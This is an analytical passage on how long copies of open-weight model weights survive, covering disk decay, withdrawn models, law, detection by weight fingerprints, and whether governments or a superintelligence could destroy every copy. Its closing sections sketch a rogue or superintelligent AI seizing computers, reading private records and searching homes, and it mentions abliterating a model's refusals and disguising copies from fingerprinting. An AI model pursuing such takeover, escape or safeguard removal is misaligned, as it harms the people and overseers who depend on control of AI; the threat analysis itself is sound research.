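Hugging Face also had a large model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its own servers. During the July 2026 break-in, it first asked American commercial models for help, but their safety features rejected the requests. It then used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack.

Copies inside one organisation can also disappear together. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (2026), which supports software for running large groups of servers, describes a cluster of 200 machines that each need their own copy of a 70-billion-parameter model. When a company running such a cluster switches to a newer model, it may delete all 200 copies in an afternoon. NTIA expects large and heavily used models to be in commercial data centres more often than small models are. The copies that would be most useful for rebuilding AI are therefore likely to be held by fewer owners, on networked machines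 whose space they need.

Evidence for deliberate offline copies is anecdotal. Some comes from *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, a 2026 thread on Nvidia's forum for owners of the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. One participant copies models to a home storage server, which mirrors itself to another server off-site. Another seals portable hard disks in bags with drying agent and carries them to a second location. This user follows the common "3-2-1" backup rule, which calls for three copies on two kinds of media, with one copy kept somewhere else. Several other participants thought the discussion was silly and belonged on a different site.

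Worries about Hugging Face have given more people a reason to do this. In November 2026 a technology blogger, Da7em, urged his readers to download the models they cared about while they still could, Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reported. His list included the large GLM-5.3, and he advised saving a model even if the reader's current computer could not run it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied, "We're not going anywhere!" Such warnings, justified or not, probably lead people to make offline copies. It is unclear how many people buy a disk to hold GLM-5.3 rather than deciding that a 9-billion-parameter model is enough.

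### What happens to a disk on a shelf

An offline copy is safe from network attacks, but it still ages, and its owner may not notice when it fails. In large data centres, roughly 1 or 2 per cent of hard disks fail in a typical year. Those disks run constantly in cooled rooms, and technicians replace the ones that fail. A disk in a cupboard wears less, but damp, heat or a house move may damage it, and its moving parts may not start after years without use.

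Flash memory, which USB sticks and solid-state drives use, is a worse choice for long storage. It stores data as electric charge that slowly leaks away without power, and leaks faster in warm or heavily used drives. The industry standard requires a consumer drive at the end of its rated writing life to hold its data for a year at 30 degrees Celsius. A new drive that someone fills once and puts away should last considerably longer, but relying on it for decades would be unwise.

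Manufacturers rate magnetic tape to last up to 30 years. LTO, the most common format, came out in 2000, so no LTO cartridge is that old yet and the figure comes from accelerated ageing tests. Finding a machine to read the tape may be the bigger problem, because recent drives read at most one earlier generation of cartridge. M-DISC, an optical disc that its makers claim lasts for centuries, holds up to 100 GB, so Kimi K3 would need 16 of them. The forum user with the sealed bags owns some M-DISCs but finds them too slow and too small for models.

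Decay can also damage only part of a file, and the effect depends on which bit changes. In the usual 16-bit format for weights, one bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the rough size of the number) and seven give the finer digits. If the last of those seven flips, the weight changes by less than 1 per cent and the model works as before. Flipping the top exponent bit changes a weight of 0.02 to about 7 × 10³⁶, which is large enough that it can spread through the calculation and make all the output nonsense.

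Quantised files limit this kind of damage. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so no flipped bit can push it far outside its normal range. But each small group of weights shares scaling factors, and an error in one of them distorts the whole group.

A careful holder can often repair a damaged file. A short program can find a weight of 10³⁶ and set it to zero, which usually does little harm in a model with hundreds of billions of other weights. Disks also correct many small errors themselves and report a block as unreadable when they cannot. Losing a typical 4,096-byte block from a copy of DeepSeek-V3 stored at 8 bits per weight removes 4,096 of its 671 billion weights. Damage to the index at the start of a file is more serious, because software uses it to locate the weights and may refuse to open the file until someone rebuilds the index. If the disk is encrypted, an owner who forgets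 the password can lose everything on it.

### How fast untouched copies disappear

A simple calculation shows what these losses could add up to. Suppose that nobody touches the 5,000 copies, and that 5 per cent of those remaining fail or disappear each year. Then:

copies left after *t* years = 5,000 × 0.95^*t*

Starting with 5,000 copies and losing 5 per cent of the remaining copies each year leaves about 1,790 after 20 years (5,000 × 0.358). This result depends heavily on the 5 per cent rate, which is an assumption. It is set somewhat higher than the failure rate of disks in data centres because people also lose and discard copies.

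| Yearly loss | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4,522 | 4,090 | 3,025 |
| 5 per cent | 2,994 | 1,792 | 385 |
| 10 per cent | 1,743 | 608 | 26 |
| 20 per cent | 537 | 58 | Probably none |

For the largest models, the higher rates may be closer to the truth in the early years. An owner who needs 1.5 TB for a better model will usually delete the old one long before the disk fails. Anyone who still has the file after five years is probably a collector or has forgotten about it, so deletions should then become rarer, but mechanical failures become more common as disks age. A constant percentage averages over both effects and could be badly wrong in any particular decade.

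New copies can offset losses. If holders lose 5 per cent of the copies each year but make 2 per cent more, about 2,700 are left after 20 years, compared with 1,790 if they make none. If they replace copies as fast as they lose them, the number stays the same, however short-lived the disks are.

Regular checking helps even more. Suppose someone keeps three copies in separate places, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year. If they never check the copies, the chance that all three are unreadable after 20 years is about 26 per cent. If they check once a year and replace any that have failed, they lose the model only if all three fail in the same year, which has about a 0.25 per cent chance of happening over the 20 years. This assumes that the owner lives that long and keeps checking.

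## What happened when released weights were withdrawn

Developers, hosts and governments sometimes try to withdraw a released model, usually by deleting the public page where people download it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that when sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub do this, they create a "significant barrier" for many casual users with bad intentions. But nobody can recall every existing copy, and a determined person can still get the model if someone has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

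The well-known cases fit both parts of this conclusion, but they are a biased sample because a deleted model that reappears across the internet makes the news, while one that nobody saved usually doesn't.

### Withdrawn models that came back

In February 2023, Meta announced its first four LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of all four on the message board 4chan. At 16 bits per weight, the models take up about 235 GB, which fits on a cheap portable disk.

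Meta responded by sending copyright notices to GitHub and Hugging Face. After one notice, GitHub disabled llama-dl, a short program by the developer Shawn Presser that downloaded the weights at high speed. By then it was too late to contain the models. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had published llama.cpp, which could run them on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned the smallest model into a chatbot called Alpaca. The original weights were still on Hugging Face in 2025, under an account called huggyllama, whose owner offered them to people who had Meta's permission but had lost their copies.

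Meta lost most of its reason to object in July 2023, when it released the successor, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence. The case therefore doesn't show what a company could achieve by pursuing copies for years.

WizardLM-2 is a clearer test because Microsoft published the weights itself before withdrawing them. On 15 April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia released two models, one with 141 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Android Authority reported that Microsoft deleted both from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The team apologised on Hugging Face for missing a required toxicity test, which measures how readily a model produces abusive text, and promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again.

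Several people who had already downloaded the weights uploaded them again to both sites. About a week after the release, 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had started offering WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available and published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

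More than two years later, the larger model was still easy to find. In July 2026, one re-upload, the Hugging Face page *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads for the previous month. Another volunteer had made quantised versions at 2 to 8 bits per weight, listed on the Hugging Face page *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*.

A few hours were enough because even large models download quickly on a good connection. At 16 bits per weight, the 141-billion-parameter model takes up about 282 GB. The table shows how long a download takes if the host can send the files as fast as the user's connection allows.

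| Model | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 282 GB | 6.3 hours | 38 minutes | 4 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |

Many people have home connections of around 100 megabits per second, and data centres often have 10 gigabits or more. A developer that regretted releasing a model the size of K3 could stop most home users from downloading a full copy by deleting it the same afternoon, but would probably be too late to stop cloud companies and anyone with a rented server.

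In late August 2024 the company Runway deleted everything in its Hugging Face account, including the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been public for almost two years. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had reported finding links to images of child sexual abuse in the model's training data, and had recommended that people stop distributing versions without safety measures where they could. Runway gave no reason for the deletion and never said whether the report had influenced it. Programs that fetched the model from the old address stopped working, but a mirror appeared on Hugging Face under a new account within days and was still there in 2025. Hugging Face left the mirror up, so the case doesn't test how well a host could suppress a model it wanted to remove.

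In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Most of the banned files were LoRA adapters, which are small enough for one person to save hundreds of them. Users organised to move the models to another host, Hugging Face, which had more than 5,000 of them by July, many under meaningless names. A separate website helped people find them.

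Hugging Face removes some models too. In early October 2026 it deleted a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The uploader had "abliterated" the model, which means finding and disabling the part of it that makes it refuse requests. A very similar model by the same person stayed online, but users had to accept conditions on a form to access it. Transformer, the news site that published the article, had also reported in June that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of American politicians. It is unclear whether any of those tools came from Civitai.

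### Models that may really be gone

The deleted GLM-5.3 variant might have disappeared completely, but that would make little practical difference, because anyone with GLM-5.3 can repeat the edit with a free program. Replacing a lost derivative usually doesn't take much work as long as the original survives. If the last copy of a base model were lost, the pretraining would be lost with it.

WizardLM-2 also had a third version, with 70 billion parameters, which the team promised for "the coming days", but Microsoft does not appear to have ever released it. Only the two models that were public for a few hours are still in circulation.

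In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Everalbum had not published the weights, so deleting its own files probably destroyed every copy.

Obscure public models are the most likely to have vanished without anyone noticing. Most models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. With the percentages from the earlier illustration (5 per cent distinct full fetches, 10 per cent of them kept), 200 downloads would leave:

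200 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1 copy

If the owner deleted such a model, at most one copy would remain on average, and often none would. Nobody seems to keep a list of deleted models and check how many are still available, so there is no survival rate to compare with the famous cases. But the record suggests that when a publisher withdraws a large model that is in demand, as WizardLM-2 was, copies remain available.

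A developer can still keep its next model private. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes Alibaba doing this with its best models from September 2025. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of WAN, its video generator, together had more than 30 million downloads. Alibaba offered version 2.5 only through its own servers, and more than 100 developers supported an unsuccessful request for the weights. The older versions remained available, and volunteers kept modifying them.

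### A closed model switched off in a day

In June 2026 the US government took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. It required Anthropic to get a licence before making Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 available to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

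The concern was that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable became publicly available again on 1 July, after 19 days, with additional safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

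Anthropic still had the weights, so it could restore the service when the government relented. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares a closed and an open release by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August.

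This control depends on the developer keeping the weights secret. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft. LLaMA leaked from a group of approved researchers, and a company that gives its weights to many partners takes a similar risk.

If the letter had concerned Kimi K3 after its weights came out, Moonshot could have closed its own service and deleted its page, but anyone with the files and enough graphics chips could have kept running the model. An order to the hosting companies that most users depend on would stop most people from using K3 while leaving all the offline copies intact. That might satisfy a government worried about misuse, but for rebuilding AI, unused copies matter as much as those in use.

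### What the law can reach

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website is generally not liable for what its users upload if it promptly removes material after the copyright owner sends a notice. Meta used such a notice to get llama-dl taken down. The uploader can file a counter-notice, and the site must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. The procedure applies to sites that host files, and there is no equivalent for copies on a disk at home.

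It is also doubtful whether anyone owns the copyright in a set of weights. American copyright law requires a human author, and an automatic process produces the weights. Most hosts comply with takedown notices anyway, because arguing the question is expensive.

Courts can order the losing side in a copyright case to destroy infringing copies. Writers, artists and photographers might seek such orders for models trained on their work, but judges disagree about whether weights contain that work. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. The same month, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. Even claimants who won a destruction order could enforce it only against the company they had sued, not against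 thousands of unknown people who had downloaded the weights.

Many developers have given up the right to withdraw permission. The large WizardLM-2 model was released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and share it. Microsoft could delete its own pages but had little basis to object to the re-uploads. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Meta's Llama licences, however, let it terminate the rights of a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the files. Meta can do this only if it knows who the user is and what they did.

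The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 reserved the licensor's right to restrict misuse of the model remotely and to update it electronically, but the weights contain no mechanism for doing either.

Export rules are harder to apply to published weights than to a closed service because US controls generally exclude information that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most capable models but exempted published ones. According to ChinaTalk, the Trump administration does not enforce those controls. The Trump administration's letter to Anthropic relied instead on a power over emerging technologies and another over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat the model itself as a controlled item and to treat access to a model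 as an export. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what counts as an export of AI is still unsettled.

A government could try to require a licence before a developer publishes weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right points, though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. In the United States, a licence requirement might conflict with constitutional protection for speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include speech protections regardless.

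China could restrict releases as well. It proposed new export controls in October 2026, and users of Chinese models worried that the supply would end. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the releases, not that it has decided to. If Beijing did stop them, American companies would keep the Chinese models they already had but wouldn't get later ones.

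The European Union has the most explicit power of withdrawal. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Enforcement of these rules began in August 2026. The Commission could probably get a model removed from the developer's own pages and from commercial services in Europe. Recalling it from users would be harder, because developers of open weights have no list of who holds copies.

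Governments can also make it illegal to possess a model. In February 2025 the British government proposed this for AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. Such a law covers copies on private drives and may persuade law-abiding owners to delete them, but the police would still have to find the remaining copies one at a time.

### Proposals in the United States in late 2026

Congress has mostly considered measures for future models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

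MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes two House bills. One of them, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. For an open model, only a review before release can prevent copies from spreading. Such a review would be difficult to impose on a company like Moonshot, which can publish from Beijing.

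The other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. It comes closest to removing existing copies, but only from the government's own machines. Both bills were in committee in mid-November.

Some in Congress want more open models, provided they are American. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November a congressional report on American companies' dependence on Chinese models recommended developing a stronger domestic alternative. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren thinks the report is vague about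 the specific security risks but right to recommend American competitors. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made this request on 2 December.

The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, so the next Congress may have different priorities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects a push for safety rules on the most capable models, but considers their scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president. The Democrats haven't settled how to handle AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own responsibilities. None of the measures described here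 would require private citizens to delete weights they already have.

### Whether persistence is a protection or a hazard

The shutdown of Fable gave many users a reason to prefer models that nobody can take away. Dawn quotes Haitham Mengad, co-founder of an AI music company, who had come to depend on Fable and began to see open models as an alternative after losing it. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that the United States would damage its own AI companies if it could cut off their foreign customers overnight.

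On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published a letter urging the US government not to impose sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. The letter went from 25 signatories to 50 within a day and came to include OpenAI and Google, but not Amazon or Anthropic, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The companies argued that open weights help innovation and security research and let companies run AI on their own infrastructure. These are mainly arguments for access to open models, and only the last depends much on keeping a copy.

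Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, who trains activists to use AI, makes a more political case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends the plan to a company, and a government can ask that company for information about its users. She can use an open model privately on her own computer, without a credit card. Gladstein concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to power the assistants activists need.

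China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so his further claim that no one can stop people from downloading models from such sites is too strong. A stored copy is most valuable to activists when the government has blocked the website, because they can still pass it on by disk.

People who see a hazard start from the same facts. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add that products built on an open model inherit its flaws, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

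How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open release may outweigh the risks. A permanent copy of a 2023 chatbot is a minor worry, but a copy of a model that can break into well-defended networks is much more serious. The developer may discover this ability only after publishing the weights.

The supply of strong open models could end as models become more capable. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models like Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either. The best weights on private disks would then stay at the level of the last open release, while closed models kept improving.

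## Whether every copy could be destroyed

The second premise is that nobody, not even a superintelligence, can destroy every copy of a capable open-weight model. Past withdrawals are weak evidence for it, because Meta and Microsoft targeted web pages and not the disks of people who had already downloaded the files. A government or an AI with more at stake might target the disks too. How hard that would be depends first on what counts as success.

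### What removal can mean

| Aim | What the destroyer has to do | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Off public hosts | Get Hugging Face, ModelScope and smaller sites to delete the files | Every private copy |
| Off connected machines | Also erase the copies on servers and home computers that a network reaches | Offline copies |
| Off all media | Also find or ruin every shelved disk, tape and memory stick | Nothing |
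| Out of use | Make sure that nobody can find or run whatever remains | Possibly many copies |

Erasing a model from all storage media removes it completely, provided the erasure includes any derivatives that could still serve as a useful starting point for rebuilding AI. Takedown notices target only public hosts. A destroyer could also make a model unusable by controlling the chips needed to run it, even if thousands of disks survived. That control would have to last, because the disks would become useful again as soon as somebody got the right hardware.

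### The chance that no copy survives

Suppose there are *N* copies, and each escapes the destroyer with probability *s*, regardless of what happens to the others. Each copy is then lost with probability 1 − *s*, and the chances multiply:

chance that no copy survives = (1 − *s*)^*N*

If a destroyer has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of the illustrative 5,000 copies, so that *s* is 0.001, five copies survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the destroyer would need a success rate of about 99.986 per cent per copy, and to have a 99 per cent chance, it would need a rate of about 99.9998 per cent.

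When *s* is small, the formula is very close to e^(−*N* × *s*), where *N* × *s* is the average number of survivors. If one copy survives on average, the destroyer has a 37 per cent chance of destroying every copy. Complete destruction becomes likely only when the average is well below one, which is harder to achieve as the number of copies grows.

| Copies | Chance that none survives, at 99% success per copy | At 99.9% success per copy | Success per copy needed for even odds |
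|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 49% | 93% | 99.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 99.86% |
| 5,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% | 99.986% |
| 50,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 99.9986% |

The first row uses the pessimistic estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. With so few copies, a thorough but imperfect campaign has a fair chance of destroying every one.

### Copies that fail together

The formula treats destroying each copy as a separate attempt, but many copies are stored on systems that run the same software. An attacker who finds a flaw in that software can use it against all of those systems on the same day.

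Suppose that 4,500 of the 5,000 copies are on connected machines and 500 are offline, though nobody has measured the real split. If an attacker must break into each connected machine separately and succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, it has a 1.1 per cent chance of destroying all the connected copies. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that a single flaw lets it into every connected machine, its overall chance rises to about 51 per cent.

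SentinelLABS warns that a single flaw could simultaneously affect a large share of the exposed machines it scanned, because they use such similar models and formats. More than 48 per cent of the machines also advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other programs. An attacker could try to make such a model delete files, possibly including its own.

But the flaw that SentinelLABS has in mind is in how a quantised model handles certain sequences of tokens, which could make the model misbehave without erasing it. Most of those machines also had small models. Companies that run the largest models often use other software and may keep backups, so one flaw is unlikely to reach every copy. A superintelligence might find dozens of flaws and use them together, which would have much the same effect as one flaw that reached every copy.

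Offline copies set the limit. If the destroyer finds each of the 500 with probability 99 per cent, then:

chance of complete removal = chance of clearing all connected machines × 0.99^500

The last term is about 0.7 per cent, so the destroyer's overall chance of success can be no higher than that, even if it is certain to clear every connected machine. If its chance of clearing the connected machines is 51 per cent, its overall chance is about 0.3 per cent.

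Offline copies can also fail together, and the chance of losing them all depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose nobody knows how good the destroyer's search is. It is equally likely to be a search that finds each disk with probability 99.99 per cent or one that finds each with probability 98 per cent. The average is still about 99 per cent, but the chance of finding all 500 disks rises from 0.7 to about 48 per cent, almost entirely because of the case where the search is excellent.

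The second premise therefore depends more on whether any one method could reach almost all the disks than on the average disk. Complete download logs matched to home addresses might come close, but they would not include anyone who got the model from a friend.

### Knowing when the search is finished

A destroyer that has found 500 disks doesn't know whether there were 500 or 501. Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it by comparing two independent catches. A destroyer could do the same. If one search finds 450 disks, another finds 440, and 396 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

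450 × 440 ÷ 396 = 500

The two searches found 494 different disks, so they missed about six. The destroyer would have to compare the lists before destroying anything, because a disk destroyed after the first search could not turn up in the second. Owners could make more copies during that delay.

The method also counts only disks that the searches could have found. If both searches relied on purchase records, a disk bought for cash would appear on neither list and would not affect the estimate.

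Governments had a similar problem accounting for every sample of smallpox. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, it asked laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to an approved site. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found six vials from the 1950s, and at least two still contained live virus. The people responsible for the vials had lost track of them rather than hidden them, as the owner of an old hard disk might lose track of a copy of a model.

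How much a leftover copy matters depends on why someone is destroying the copies. A government trying to reduce misuse can accept a few leftover copies, but an AI trying to rule out a rival permanently would have to keep watching for signs that someone was using one of them.

### Recognising a converted or retrained copy

A destroyer that wants to spare people's other files has to be able to recognise the model. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the kind torrents use to check files. A hash reliably identifies an unaltered copy, but changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. The original's hash therefore won't match a copy that has been quantised, fine-tuned or converted to another file format.

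Labels are not much help either. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model, and that nobody verifies the parents listed for the rest.

A better approach is to infer ancestry from the weights. Current language models are stacks of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to a running list of *d* numbers. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the weight matrices inside a block into a single *d* × *d* matrix, *M*, and split it in two:

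*M* = (tr(*M*) ÷ *d*) × *I* + *E*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged, and tr(*M*) is the sum of the entries on *M*'s diagonal. Training produces the first part in any model of this design, so it is not evidence of ancestry. The remainder, *E*, is specific to one model and its descendants. Thakur and Khoury compare *E* between matching blocks of two models and average the similarities. Related models score close to 1 and unrelated models close to 0.

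The method was tested on small language models with about 30 million parameters. In 21 pairs, one model was made from the other by further training, merging a LoRA adapter, pruning or quantisation. The models in the other 24 pairs were unrelated, and the method's scores separated the two groups perfectly. The method also correctly sorted ten public models with the LLaMA-2 architecture into three relatives and seven independent models. Kimi K3 has more than 90,000 times as many parameters as the small test models, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on it.

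Someone hiding a copy could shuffle the units inside each block, which changes the file without changing what the model computes. This weakens or defeats several older methods of comparing models, but it doesn't change Thakur and Khoury's score. Removing a few whole blocks would be a better disguise, since their method compares only models with the same number of blocks and width. The model would lose some quality, but further training could probably restore part of it.

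The method also treats a model trained from scratch on another model's answers as unrelated to that model. It would presumably link DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was made by training Qwen's weights on DeepSeek-R1's answers, to Qwen but not to DeepSeek-R1. This fits the definition of complete removal, which covers only models made from the original's weights. A destroyer that also wanted to eliminate models trained on R1's answers would have a much larger task.

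Searching a site with millions of models this way would require transferring a lot of data, but a sample of each model's weights may be enough. Bin Adil and Aamir take weights from fixed positions in each model. A merged model's sample is roughly a weighted mixture of its parents' samples, so they can work out the proportions. For one merge, their estimates were within 0.011 of the published values.

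A host that wanted to delete a dangerous variant but keep the original would also need to know which came first. Most similarity scores can't show this because they are the same in both directions. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a way to tell which model was derived from the other.

All these methods need access to the weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) presents a fingerprint based on a model's output, so an investigator could use it on a model running on somebody else's server. The fingerprint still works after quantisation, but *TokenPrint* warns that output alone cannot reliably establish exactly where a model came from. A model stored on an unused disk produces no output, and if the owner has encrypted it, even a searcher who has the disk cannot tell what it contains.

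That protects the copy only if the destroyer cares about the other data. Otherwise, it can wipe every disk it finds without needing to identify what is on it.

### What governments could do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for governments, and it would leave existing copies in place. It drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work on MIRI's technical governance team and believe superintelligence could kill everyone, so they would have every reason to propose removing the copies if they thought it would work.

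Their draft agreement bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which it limits to 10²³ FLOP. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They write that because many of these models have open weights, it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them", but they think governments could prevent large modifications.

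The draft does this by controlling chips. Within 120 days, countries would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 such chips to be easy to find, and probably those with 10,000 too. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

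The limits leave a gap that someone with a stored model could exploit. Under the draft, inspectors must approve any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s running efficiently would reach that threshold in 7.3 days and the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. The owner would not have to declare a cluster of this size. Training past the first week without approval would be illegal, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice it.

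The draft also limits an undeclared cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1.28 TB. K3's files take up 1.56 TB, so nobody could hold the whole model in fast memory without declaring the cluster. For the largest models, controlling chips can therefore partly substitute for finding and deleting copies.

Scher and colleagues considered going further and scrapping the chips and the factories that make them. They accept that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They rejected the idea because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they think monitoring would be enough.

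This tolerance depends on existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues write that if a model could cause a catastrophe without more training, governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means. They wrote this eight months before K3 came out. A treaty negotiated after a more dangerous open release might have to be much stricter.

Governments might also act in an emergency. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do quickly and alone against a hostile AI running on computers around the world. He concludes that none of the three options he considers is reliable. These options target a running system, and most would work even less well against stored files.

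The most drastic method is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out pulses that induce damaging voltages in electronics. Long cables pick up far more energy than short wires, buildings weaken the pulse, and devices without power may fare better. An unplugged disk in a metal cabinet is therefore among the least vulnerable targets, and its data can survive even if its circuit board burns out. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse over a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, so covering all of it would take about 1,500. The attack would probably damage power grids more than archives, and the loss of power might put models and nearly everything else out of use.

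Another option is to shut down the internet, for instance by taking control of the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the main servers have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day, although a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would contain the AI but not eradicate it. It would stop people from sharing new copies, but it could also make stored weights harder to destroy, because every connected copy would go offline.

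Vermeer's third option is to release other AI systems, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. He considers these tools more promising but highly speculative, partly because a system independent enough to succeed might itself escape control. Such a system could delete a stored file more easily than a running AI on any machine it could reach, because the file cannot fight back or move, but it could not reach a copy on a disconnected drive on a shelf.

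### What a superintelligence could do

Many of the obstacles that stop governments from destroying every copy come from limited staff or legal restrictions. Police need warrants, investigators can follow only a few leads at a time, and no agency can read every download log, delivery record and private message that might mention a disk. A superintelligence that had taken over enough computers might read all of these records and follow all the leads at once.

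Searching homes is also largely a matter of labour. The world has roughly two billion households, so a million machines that each searched ten homes a day would visit them all in about 200 days. Such a search is physically possible, although the AI would first have to build the machines or get people to do the work, and owners could move or bury their disks in the meantime.

Other limits are physical. An unplugged disk sends no signal, so the AI can learn about it only from a record or by getting something close enough to detect it. If the owner told nobody and has since died, there may be no record for even a very intelligent AI to find. Good encryption is nearly as firm a limit, because a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. However, the owner may have picked a weak password.

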